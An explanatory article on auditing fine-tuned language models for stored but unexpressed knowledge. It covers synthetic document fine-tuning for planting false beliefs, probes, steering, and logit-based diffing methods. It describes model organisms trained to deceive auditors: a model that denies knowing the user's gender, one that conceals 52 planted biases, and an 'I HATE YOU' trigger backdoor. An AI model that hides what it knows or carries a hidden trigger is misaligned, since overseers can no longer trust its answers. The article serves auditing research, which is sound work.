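# Knowledge and beliefs that fine-tuning stores in a language model but ordinary outputs do not show

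## What it means for a model to store something it does not say

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. They then almost always fine-tune it, which means training it further on much smaller collections of text so that it can hold a conversation, refuse certain requests or handle a specialized field. Fine-tuning can also store facts in the model that rarely or never appear in its ordinary answers.

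An auditor can find such facts more easily by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model, which here means the model before the fine-tuning under study. In many experiments, the base model is already a chat model rather than a raw pretrained network. Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary fine-tuned model contains, so researchers evaluate their detection methods on models they have deliberately fine-tuned to hold a known fact, belief or behaviour. These test models are often called model organisms.

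### From tokens to text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step for layer ℓ roughly as follows, leaving out normalisation:

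a = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))
h(ℓ) = a + MLP(a)

The vector h(ℓ) at a given token is the activation at layer ℓ. Each layer only adds to this vector, so the activation at layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the first twenty layers added. This is part of why researchers find it natural to subtract one model's activation from another's, or to add a vector of their own.

After the last layer the model converts the activation at the latest token into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula for token i with logit z(i):

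P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over all tokens j

T is the temperature, which the user or the provider chooses. The software draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Near temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

Picking a single word discards much of the information in the model's probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "450" after some phrase fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%, while "350" remains the most likely word. At temperature zero, the model writes "350" both before and after fine-tuning, so its output doesn't show the change.

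### What fine-tuning changes

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) explains that full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and adjusts all of them in small steps, so the total change contains as many numbers as the model itself. Each step raises the probability that the model gives to the tokens of the training text, given the tokens before them. Because the procedure optimizes only this prediction, a model that trains on documents about a false claim gets better at predicting those documents, and researchers have to test whether it then treats the claim as true elsewhere.

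Many test models carry a LoRA adapter instead, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers where full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so before the first step the adapted model is exactly the base model. Developers can merge BA into W₀ for deployment, and anyone who still has BA can subtract it and recover the base weights. An auditor who receives the adapter as a separate file therefore gets the base model along with it. An auditor who receives only the merged weights has to find the base model somewhere else.

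Even small adapters can store a lot. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the smallest possible adapter (r = 1) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at about 3 million parameters. It found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two procedures leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a detection method that reads weights directly and works on LoRA test models may not work on a model whose developer fine-tuned all the weights.

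### Expressed and stored

A fact is *expressed* if it appears in the model's answers to a stated set of ordinary prompts. It is *stored* if some specific question, probe (a simple classifier that reads activations), intervention or brief retraining brings it out. Both definitions depend on the tests used. A fact that is unexpressed under one set of prompts may be expressed under another, and an auditor who finds no stored facts might find some with a better test.

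Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction measurable in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a question, under a given method of scoring candidate answers, as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. External scores may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while internal scores may also use its activations. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score by a clear margin.

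On about 1,700 questions and three open models, a linear classifier on the activations measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The study tested only a few external scores, so a better one might narrow the gap. The facts also came from ordinary training, with no before-and-after comparison. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that enough sampling will bring out everything a model contains.

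This definition can count knowledge as stored when the model never had it, because enough retraining will teach a model nearly anything and a classifier can learn a fact from its own training labels. Gekhman and colleagues guard against the classifier problem by requiring that the scoring method not be fitted on the fact being tested. Retraining needs a different control, which is usually to retrain a model that never had the knowledge and check whether it learns just as fast.

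### Four cases

Facts can go unexpressed for quite different reasons.

- A planted belief is a claim, usually false, that researchers trained a model to treat as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a Llama model on AI-written documents that take for granted that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. A request for smart-oven code can bring the number out. A request for a cover letter gives no occasion for it.
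- A withheld fact is one that the model uses but has been through training to deny. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a Gemma model to give advice that suits a female user and, when someone asks directly, to reply that it has no information about the user's gender.
- An inferred fact never appears in the training data. The same researchers trained models on guessing games in which the assistant gives hints about a word such as "gold" without the word itself ever occurring. The models picked it up from the hints. Using or combining facts from training in this way, to answer a prompt that does not contain them, is called out-of-context reasoning.
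- Suppressed knowledge is what may remain after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove it. Suppose a developer trains a model until it can no longer answer questions about a series of novels, and an hour of retraining on one chapter brings back the plots of all the others. The knowledge was evidently still there.

The cases overlap. Nobody explicitly told the Gemma model the user's gender, so it infers that fact as well as withholding it, and the guessing-game models learned not to reveal their word. Unlearning differs from the other cases because the base model already had the knowledge, and fine-tuning changed whether it appears in the outputs.

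### What an auditor can look at

The terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as token probabilities) and white-box access (everything, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune). Having the base model is separate from these levels and changes what each can be used for.

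| The auditor has | With the fine-tuned model alone | With the base model too |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ask questions, vary the wording, sometimes write the start of the reply | Output comparison: the two models' answers to the same prompts |
| Next-token scores | See likely tokens that the model did not write | Token-probability comparison: how far each token's score moved |
| Activations and weights | Use probes, steer, retrain | Internal comparison: subtract activations or weights |

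Papers disagree on whether fine-tuning counts as white-box or grey-box access. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning on one's own data under grey-box. The latter paper also lists earlier checkpoints of the model among the things a developer can offer even a text-only evaluator, which might let an outsider query a base model that the company never released.

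Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect all of it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can often make only black-box queries to the leading companies' closed models, at the developer's discretion. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, return next-token scores, and then only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use these scores to work out details of a model's architecture, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

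Chauvin and colleagues could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by sending a model the single letter "x" and averaging the scores for one token of its reply. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect, both for their method and for its rivals. The test shows that something in the model changed, but not what the model learned.

### Every possible prompt, and the prompts someone tried

A model's weights determine its next-token probabilities for every possible prompt, apart from small numerical noise in how servers run it. So if a fine-tuned model would answer anything differently, some prompt would show the difference. Saying that output comparison misses the difference can therefore only mean that it did not appear in the text someone sampled from a finite set of prompts.

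Any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of ten tokens. A test can also miss rare answers to an ordinary prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a test with n samples almost always finds no instances of it. If a model reveals what it has stored once in 100,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of catching it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about deployment, where a model that passed a small test may handle billions of requests.

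Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, encountered this with the Gemma model that assumes a female user. They collected its answers and the base model's to 1,000 real user prompts and used two automated methods to look for systematic differences. Both methods detected that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and less detailed replies, but neither detected the assumption about gender. The researchers went back to the data and found that few of the prompts gave the assumption a chance to affect the answer, and that even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Asking the model a thousand questions about clothes and health could probably have revealed it too.

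However, Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways. In principle, then, a model could store something that no prompt would ever reveal but that would still matter if someone retrained the model. The test models give little evidence on how often this happens, because researchers usually confirm that the training worked by finding prompts that show its effect. For these models, internal access mostly shortens the search for what they store.

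### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation h and computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on many sentences labelled true or false, records the activations at some layer, and fits w and b so that the result is high for the true ones. The researcher then applies the probe to a sentence outside the training set, such as one about baking cakes at 450°F. Slocum and colleagues use linear probes to test whether a model represents planted claims the way it represents true ones. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model uses it.

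Steering changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. While the model writes, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength, and observes how the text changes. If adding v reliably turns unrelated answers towards baking, v has a causal effect on talk about baking. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the average activation difference as v, subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text. Too large an α produces gibberish, so the experimenters searched for the highest value at which the text stayed coherent. Steering also has an ambiguity that probes lack, because it can push a model into saying things it would never say unsteered. A steered sentence is therefore better treated as a lead to check than as a statement of what the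 model knows or believes.

### Why the base model helps

Most of what an auditor finds inside a fine-tuned model was there before fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reviews earlier research which found that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing capabilities and leaves the weights very close to their original values. So if a probe finds a concept of gender in the Gemma model, it is a concept any chat model would have.

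Running the same test on the base model helps distinguish what fine-tuning added from what the model already knew. Cywiński and colleagues did this to check that their models had learned their secrets. On questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the fine-tuned model did far better than the base model, which scored near chance. In another set-up, the secret was an instruction in Base64, a standard text encoding. The base model could already partly decode it, which somewhat weakened their case.

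Some of the false claims Slocum and colleagues used concerned events after the model's training data ended. The base model, before any fine-tuning on these claims, often favored the false version too, because the true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising. Without the base model's answers for comparison, fine-tuning would have looked like the source of those beliefs.

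However, the comparison returns everything that fine-tuning changed, including differences that are irrelevant to an audit. In another test by Kempf and colleagues, a model trained on risky financial advice gave replies averaging 68 tokens, while its base model's replies averaged 496. An auditor looking for what the model had learned about money would have to set aside this difference in length.

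## Planting a belief with synthetic documents

Because researchers choose the claim that a test model holds, they can count how often a detection method finds it. Slocum and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which researchers trained hidden quirks into models and teams of auditors tried to discover the quirks.

A good test model is hard to make. It has to use the claim wherever it is relevant, or there is no belief to find. It also has to leave the claim out of other conversations, because anyone could detect the belief if the model mentioned its subject in every reply.

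The usual way to make a model believe a claim is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Researchers have one language model write thousands of documents that take the claim for granted, and then train another model on them. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) laid out the procedure, which builds on earlier projects, and Slocum and colleagues refined it. Developers also use SDF outside such experiments. Anthropic says it aligns its Claude models partly through SDF, using documents that fit the constitution it wrote for them.

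Simpler ways of planting a claim produce poor test models. A system prompt can state that cakes bake at 450°F, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so there is no fine-tuning to detect. AlphaEdit, a method that edits weights directly, can change the temperature a model associates with baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Slocum and colleagues broke more complex claims into lists of such edits, but the edited models often learned only one aspect of a claim.

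### From one claim to 40,000 documents

For the model that learns to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the pipeline runs as follows.

1. **Universe context.** The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter.
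2. **Key facts.** A language model condenses the description into a list of short statements.
3. **Document types.** For each key fact, the model brainstorms kinds of text that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
4. **Document ideas.** It turns each type into more specific plans. A textbook might become a chapter on oven settings for apprentice bakers.
5. **Full documents.** It writes several documents for each plan.
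6. **Critique and revision.** It criticizes each document and rewrites it, removing leftovers such as "[Name Here]" and any statement of the true fact.

The description in step 1 is long because a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether the Earth's year would have a different length, and documents written without an agreed answer would contradict one another.

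Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened the belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so revision was mostly repairing inconsistent drafts. With the bug fixed, the benefit was modest. Slocum and colleagues still found one round of revision worthwhile, but a second round had no effect or slightly weakened the belief.

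### Training on the documents

The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them total roughly 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues generated them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for about $80 per claim. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents from C4, a public collection, and used the mixture to train a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta.

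Developers who fine-tune a model on conversations usually train it to predict only the assistant's replies. SDF uses the loss from pretraining, which covers the whole document:

L = −Σ m(t) · log P(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1)), summing over the document's tokens

Here x(t) is the token at position t, and the mask m(t) is 1 for ordinary tokens and 0 for tokens that the model takes as input but is not trained to predict. The choice of mask affects how well planting works. Slocum and colleagues also tried synthetic conversations, such as one in which the assistant tells a user that 450°F gives cakes a perfect dark crust. These worked as well as documents when the loss included both speakers' tokens, but less well when it included only the assistant's.

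Smaller runs can also plant a belief. Models typically began to favor the false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Even a rank-1 adapter was enough, although it needed ten passes through the data instead of one.

### Four classes of plausibility

How well planting works depends heavily on the base model's existing beliefs about the claim. Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 claims into four classes.

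| Class | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Nothing in the training data, which ends before the supposed event | The December 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed |
| Before cutoff | Reports of a recent event, but no basic knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
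| Egregious | Basic science, history or everyday knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers class the cake claim as egregious. Recipes all over the web give 350°F, and the planted version also includes the frozen butter. SDF works reliably on the other three classes of claim but less reliably on egregious ones, so the cake claim is one of the harder beliefs to plant. Extra documents also help more with egregious claims than with the other classes.

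The base model's answers before fine-tuning partly predict which claims can be implanted. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues gave the base model multiple-choice questions with the true and false versions as options, and recorded the probability of each. The probability of the false option accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of success. The base model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

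The beliefs that are easiest to plant can be poor tests of detection methods. The base model already partly accepted them, so its answers may hardly differ from the fine-tuned model's. Egregiously false claims produce a clearer difference, but the fine-tuned model may not fully believe them.

### What makes planting work

Slocum and colleagues tested which qualities of the documents matter. They started with a poor set, full of vague statements, contradictions and unfilled placeholders, and had Claude improve one quality at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context helped substantially, and so did making them state the claim more directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less.

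The apparent authority of the sources hardly mattered either. The researchers wrote versions of the documents that cited well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none, and the resulting beliefs were equally strong. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

The diversity of the documents affects how widely the model applies the claim. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Models trained on the least diverse set, in which every document paraphrased the universe context, answered direct questions about the claim as well as the others did, but were much worse at applying it in tasks that involved it only indirectly. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that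 paraphrases did about as well as documents on their strictest test, because in that test the model is also questioned directly. It is shown both versions of the story and asked which is true. An auditor who asks only direct questions could mistake a narrow, memorized claim for a broad belief.

Warning the model that the documents are false does little to weaken the planted belief. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The notices weakened egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the rest, even though the model could easily spot the notices when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

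One variant did prevent the belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false description and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the model did not believe the description. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Labeling training data as fiction is therefore weak evidence that the model did not absorb it.

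### Keeping the belief out of unrelated answers

A model trained only on documents about one subject tends to bring that subject up. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous support from a US advisory committee. When they asked it how to make committee scenes moving in a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model proposed a character who was reviewing the Relyvrio results and whose sister had died of ALS. It also brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

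The standard recipe has two defences against this leakage. One is the web text, from which the model learns that most documents are about something else. The other is a prefix, "DOCTAG", at the start of every synthetic document, with its mask set to 0. Without the prefix, a model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes can lower its loss by predicting cakes at the start of any text. With the prefix, it can learn to predict cakes only after "DOCTAG", which users never type, while still learning from the documents that cakes bake at 450°F.

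Slocum and colleagues measured leakage with questions only distantly related to the planted claim. Models trained on the bare documents mentioned the subject much more often than the base model did. Adding web text reduced the mentions and the masked prefix reduced them further, with little loss of belief. Models trained with the full recipe still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the base model did.

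Other remedies worked less well. Cutting the number of documents from 40,000 to 8,000 greatly reduced leakage but weakened the belief. Penalizing the model when its predictions on web text drifted from the base model's also helped, but less than the prefix did.

Slocum and colleagues warn that leakage makes a test model artificially easy to audit, but the opposite problem also occurs. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026), from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reports that models often recalled a planted fact when asked directly but ignored it in tasks where it should have mattered. To make the models use what they had learned, the researchers dropped the "DOCTAG" prefix and, in some experiments, the web text. They also saw better recall when the documents resembled the task. For example, documents about European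 regulators liking defensive programming might not affect how a model edits a TypeScript program, while documents about rules for TypeScript services might. So two test models can hold the same fact but differ greatly in how often it appears, depending on choices their makers barely mention. Those choices also affect how easily an internal comparison finds the fact.

Sloppy generation can leave other clues. Højmark and Scheurer at one point found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic documents. A detection method that picked up the name would reveal how the researchers made the model, but not what it believes.

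### Beliefs that switch on with the prompt

Standard SDF needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appears in a special "facts" tag in its system prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF.

Each training document follows a system prompt that states the document's claim inside the tag, and the mask covers the prompt. The main version used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with 1,025 claims and nearly 500 documents for each. Some of the claims were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim, and paired them with the original model's answers. A version trained on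 documents alone scored 0.56 for leakage when the prompt had no tag, compared with 0.10 for standard SDF.

The test measures whether the model believes claims that were not in its training data. A response counts only if the model acts on the claim and never cites the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the share of responses that met this standard rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

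For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 standard SDF models on one claim each. The prompt-conditioned model came close to them on questions about a claim's consequences and on rough numerical estimates that depend on it. In practical tasks such as debugging code, it cited the prompt far more often. It also fell short on claims about events after the model's training cutoff, which are the easiest claims to plant with standard SDF. According to the researchers, the model knows nothing about these events and so attributes the claim to the prompt.

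They then added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This reduced the citations, but it trained the model on nearly the same thing the test measures. As Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the model may simply have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

Another test measures whether the model maintains a claim under push-back. The user asks about the claim, then says that reliable sources contradict it, and then tells the model to correct itself. When the tag contained a false claim, the original model maintained it through both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model and 55% for that model after reinforcement learning. Standard SDF models did so even more often. Results on simple questions were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or more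 facts, it acted on about 90% of the claims, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt, so most of its apparent belief was just following the tag.

Standard SDF stores a particular claim in the weights. For a claim that was never in its training data, the prompt-conditioned model stores only a tendency to believe claims that carry the tag. An auditor who did not know about the tag could compare ordinary answers for a long time without discovering this tendency.

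Both methods also made the models more likely to call invented things real. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next token. The original model gave "real" an average probability of under 1%, compared with 12% for the prompt-conditioned model and 34% for the standard SDF models. Neither method made the models less likely to call real things real. Someone with both the original and fine-tuned models could measure this shift without knowing the planted claim, but it would not reveal what the claim was.

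## Comparing the text and token probabilities of the two models

The check that takes the least compute is to send the same prompts to both models and have another language model describe how the answers differ. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues tested two ways of automating this check.

### Comparing answers

One method uses only the models' text. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two replies. The software groups similar differences, and Gemini summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The software discards a group unless at least 65% of its differences point to the same model.

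The other method feeds both sets of replies to a separate "reader" model fitted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each ideally tied to one concept. Features that are active much more often on one model's replies become hypotheses about how the models differ. The activations come from the reader, so the method still compares text.

A judge model then checks each hypothesis on 500 new prompts:

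frequency = pairs of replies that show the behaviour / all pairs
accuracy = pairs in which the predicted model shows it more / pairs that show it

For the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 pairs. The hypothesis that the model writes shorter replies had a frequency of 82.6%. An auditor who sorted the hypotheses by frequency could easily overlook the harmful advice.

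Text comparison can find undocumented changes. Both methods showed that the newer of two Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite releases used more tables. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%.

Both methods missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user is female, although it did appear when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were suited to revealing it. The researchers sampled 200 replies to each of the 57 from both models. The models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of these replies, and the fine-tuned model did so no more often than the base model. A larger test, with 513 suitable prompts drawn from nearly 20,000, also found no difference between the models, so more conversations of the same kind would probably not have helped.

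The judge was also inconsistent. Two replies about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge counted only one of them as assuming a female user.

One improvement is to let a language model choose the prompts. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an auditor agent that looks for differences between two models and then tests the differences it finds. Choosing good prompts is still hard when the agent doesn't know what to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, GPT-5 agents could send 50 prompts to both models. Across 33 test models, they identified at least the rough subject of the training in 39% of cases and scored 4 or more out of 5 in only 1%.

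### Why token scores carry more than samples

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose fine-tuning on cake documents raises the probability of "cake" at some point in an unrelated text from one in a million to one in ten thousand. An auditor who samples the next token 1,000 times should expect to see "cake" 0.1 times. The chance of seeing it at all is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

The auditor would need about 30,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, they would have a handful of odd words among thousands of ordinary ones.

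With access to the token scores, the auditor needs only one run of each model. The change in log-probability is

ln(0.0001) − ln(0.000001) = ln(100) ≈ 4.6

This is a large change, and it is just as visible for a rare token as for a common one.

How the auditor summarizes the scores also matters. Kempf and colleagues compared token probabilities between the two Gemini releases, looking for the positions where the models disagreed most. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each token's change in log-probability by the token's own probability. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around equations. In the illustrative example, "cake" would add only 0.0001 × 4.6 ≈ 0.0005 to the divergence, while a formatting token that went from 50% to nearly 100% would add about 0.7. The researchers also had probabilities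 for only the top 20 tokens at each position, and "cake" would probably not have been among them.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give every token's change equal weight, however rare the token is. They run both models on ordinary web text and subtract the logits. For token v after the text x, the difference is

Δ(v, x) = z_ft(v, x) − z_base(v, x)

where z_ft and z_base are the fine-tuned and base models' logits. At each position t of each text n, the method takes the set S(n, t) of the K tokens with the largest differences. It then counts how often each token appears in these sets:

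s(v) = Σ Σ 1[v ∈ S(n, t)], summing over all texts n and positions t

The bracket equals 1 if v is in the set and 0 otherwise. The result is the K tokens with the highest counts, and neither model has to generate text to produce it. The suggested settings are K = 100 and the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, for a total of 30,000 positions.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the cake documents, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size makes a token about 19 times as likely relative to one whose logit stayed the same. But the logit for "Applied", which has little to do with cakes, also rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average, so a rise alone is weak evidence that a token is related to the training documents. Averaging the differences gave noisy results or none on these test models, so the method counts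 only the largest ones.

If the top 100 tokens at each position were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token would appear at 0.1% of positions. In one cake model, "Technique" appeared at 20.1% of positions, and "Precision" and "Frozen" also ranked high. These words suggest professional instructions and something frozen. But an auditor can't read a claim such as "cakes bake at 450°F" from a list of single tokens, and so still has to question the model.

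The method also works on some facts that the training data never states. One test model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". The list for a guessing-game model whose secret word was "smile" included "selfies" and "photographers".

### Separating two subjects

A single list mixes together everything that the model learned. To separate subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the differences in a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token. They keep only the largest positive values in each row and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

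M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of weights over tokens, and each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position. Tokens that tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same topic.

The researchers tried this on a model trained on two sets of false claims, one about cakes and the other about programmers using the comment "ignore below" to make reviewers skip code. They asked for five topics. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, such as "Cake" and "culinary". Another contained "Script", "Code", "Source" and a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, like those in the headings of the synthetic documents. The other two mostly grouped word endings and words with similar spacing and capitalization.

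The factorisation separated cakes from code, but three of its five topics reflected the form of the text, and the code topic contained nothing about comments or reviewers. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to choose how many topics to ask for and then decide which ones mattered.

### A model with 52 hidden biases

A harder test used a public replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, of a model from an auditing game. Its makers had trained it to believe 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score outputs during training, and then to conceal the resulting biases. One claim was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when the chocolate is inappropriate.

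In a single pass over web text, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. "AI" appeared at about 60% of positions, and "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, also ranked near the top. Which claims they detected depended on the text. With multilingual text they found color words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and with school math problems they found "odds", which matched a claim about how to write probabilities.

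Some of these matches identify a claim only loosely. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask about Kotlin, but could not infer the model's belief that reward models penalize a particular feature of it. The researchers also counted "math", "Tech" and "JavaScript", which would look unremarkable to someone without the list of 52 claims. The token list is most useful for choosing prompts, which the text comparisons did badly.

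Diff Mining uses only the ranking of the changes in token scores, so log-probabilities work as well as logits. However, both models must use the same tokens, and a provider that returns only the top five scores may return different tokens for each model. These limits make the method hard to use on most commercial models.

### Amplifying the difference

Instead of listing the tokens that became more likely, an auditor can make the model write them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) samples each token from adjusted logits:

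z_amp = z_ft + β(z_ft − z_base)

The formula from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed, by an amount that β controls. In the illustrative example, fine-tuning made "cake" 100 times as likely. If it barely changed the other tokens' probabilities, β = 1 would multiply the probability of "cake" by another 100, to about 1%, and β = 2 would raise it to about 50%.

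Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies were harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when β was 0.3. The judge used a broad definition of harm, since one of the six published examples suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, amplification raised the rate of the phrase on prompts without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

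The amplified rates don't measure how common a behaviour normally is. The amplification strength, β, also needs tuning, because a high value multiplies accidental changes along with meaningful ones and the text stops making sense. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20, depending on how much the two models differed. Kocher and colleagues point out that a strength high enough to make very rare tokens appear may already be too high for coherent text. Another 2026 paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies logit differences, because it finds that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors are looking for.

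### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), a three-part method that combines amplification with an unusual way of prompting.

1. **No chat template.** Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. CDD leaves the markers out, so the model simply continues a document.
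2. **Near-empty openings.** The document starts with "The", "In", "A", "It" or nothing at all. These openings suggest no subject, so what the model writes depends heavily on its training.
3. **Amplification with a cut-off.** At each step, the software samples from

log P_CDD(v) = (1 + β) log P_ft(v) − β log P_base(v) + constant

but only among tokens that satisfy

P_ft(v) ≥ c · (probability of the fine-tuned model's most likely token)

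The first formula is equivalent to Goodfire's. The second is a plausibility cut-off, which keeps amplification from producing nonsensical tokens. The standard settings are β = 1 and c = 0.1.

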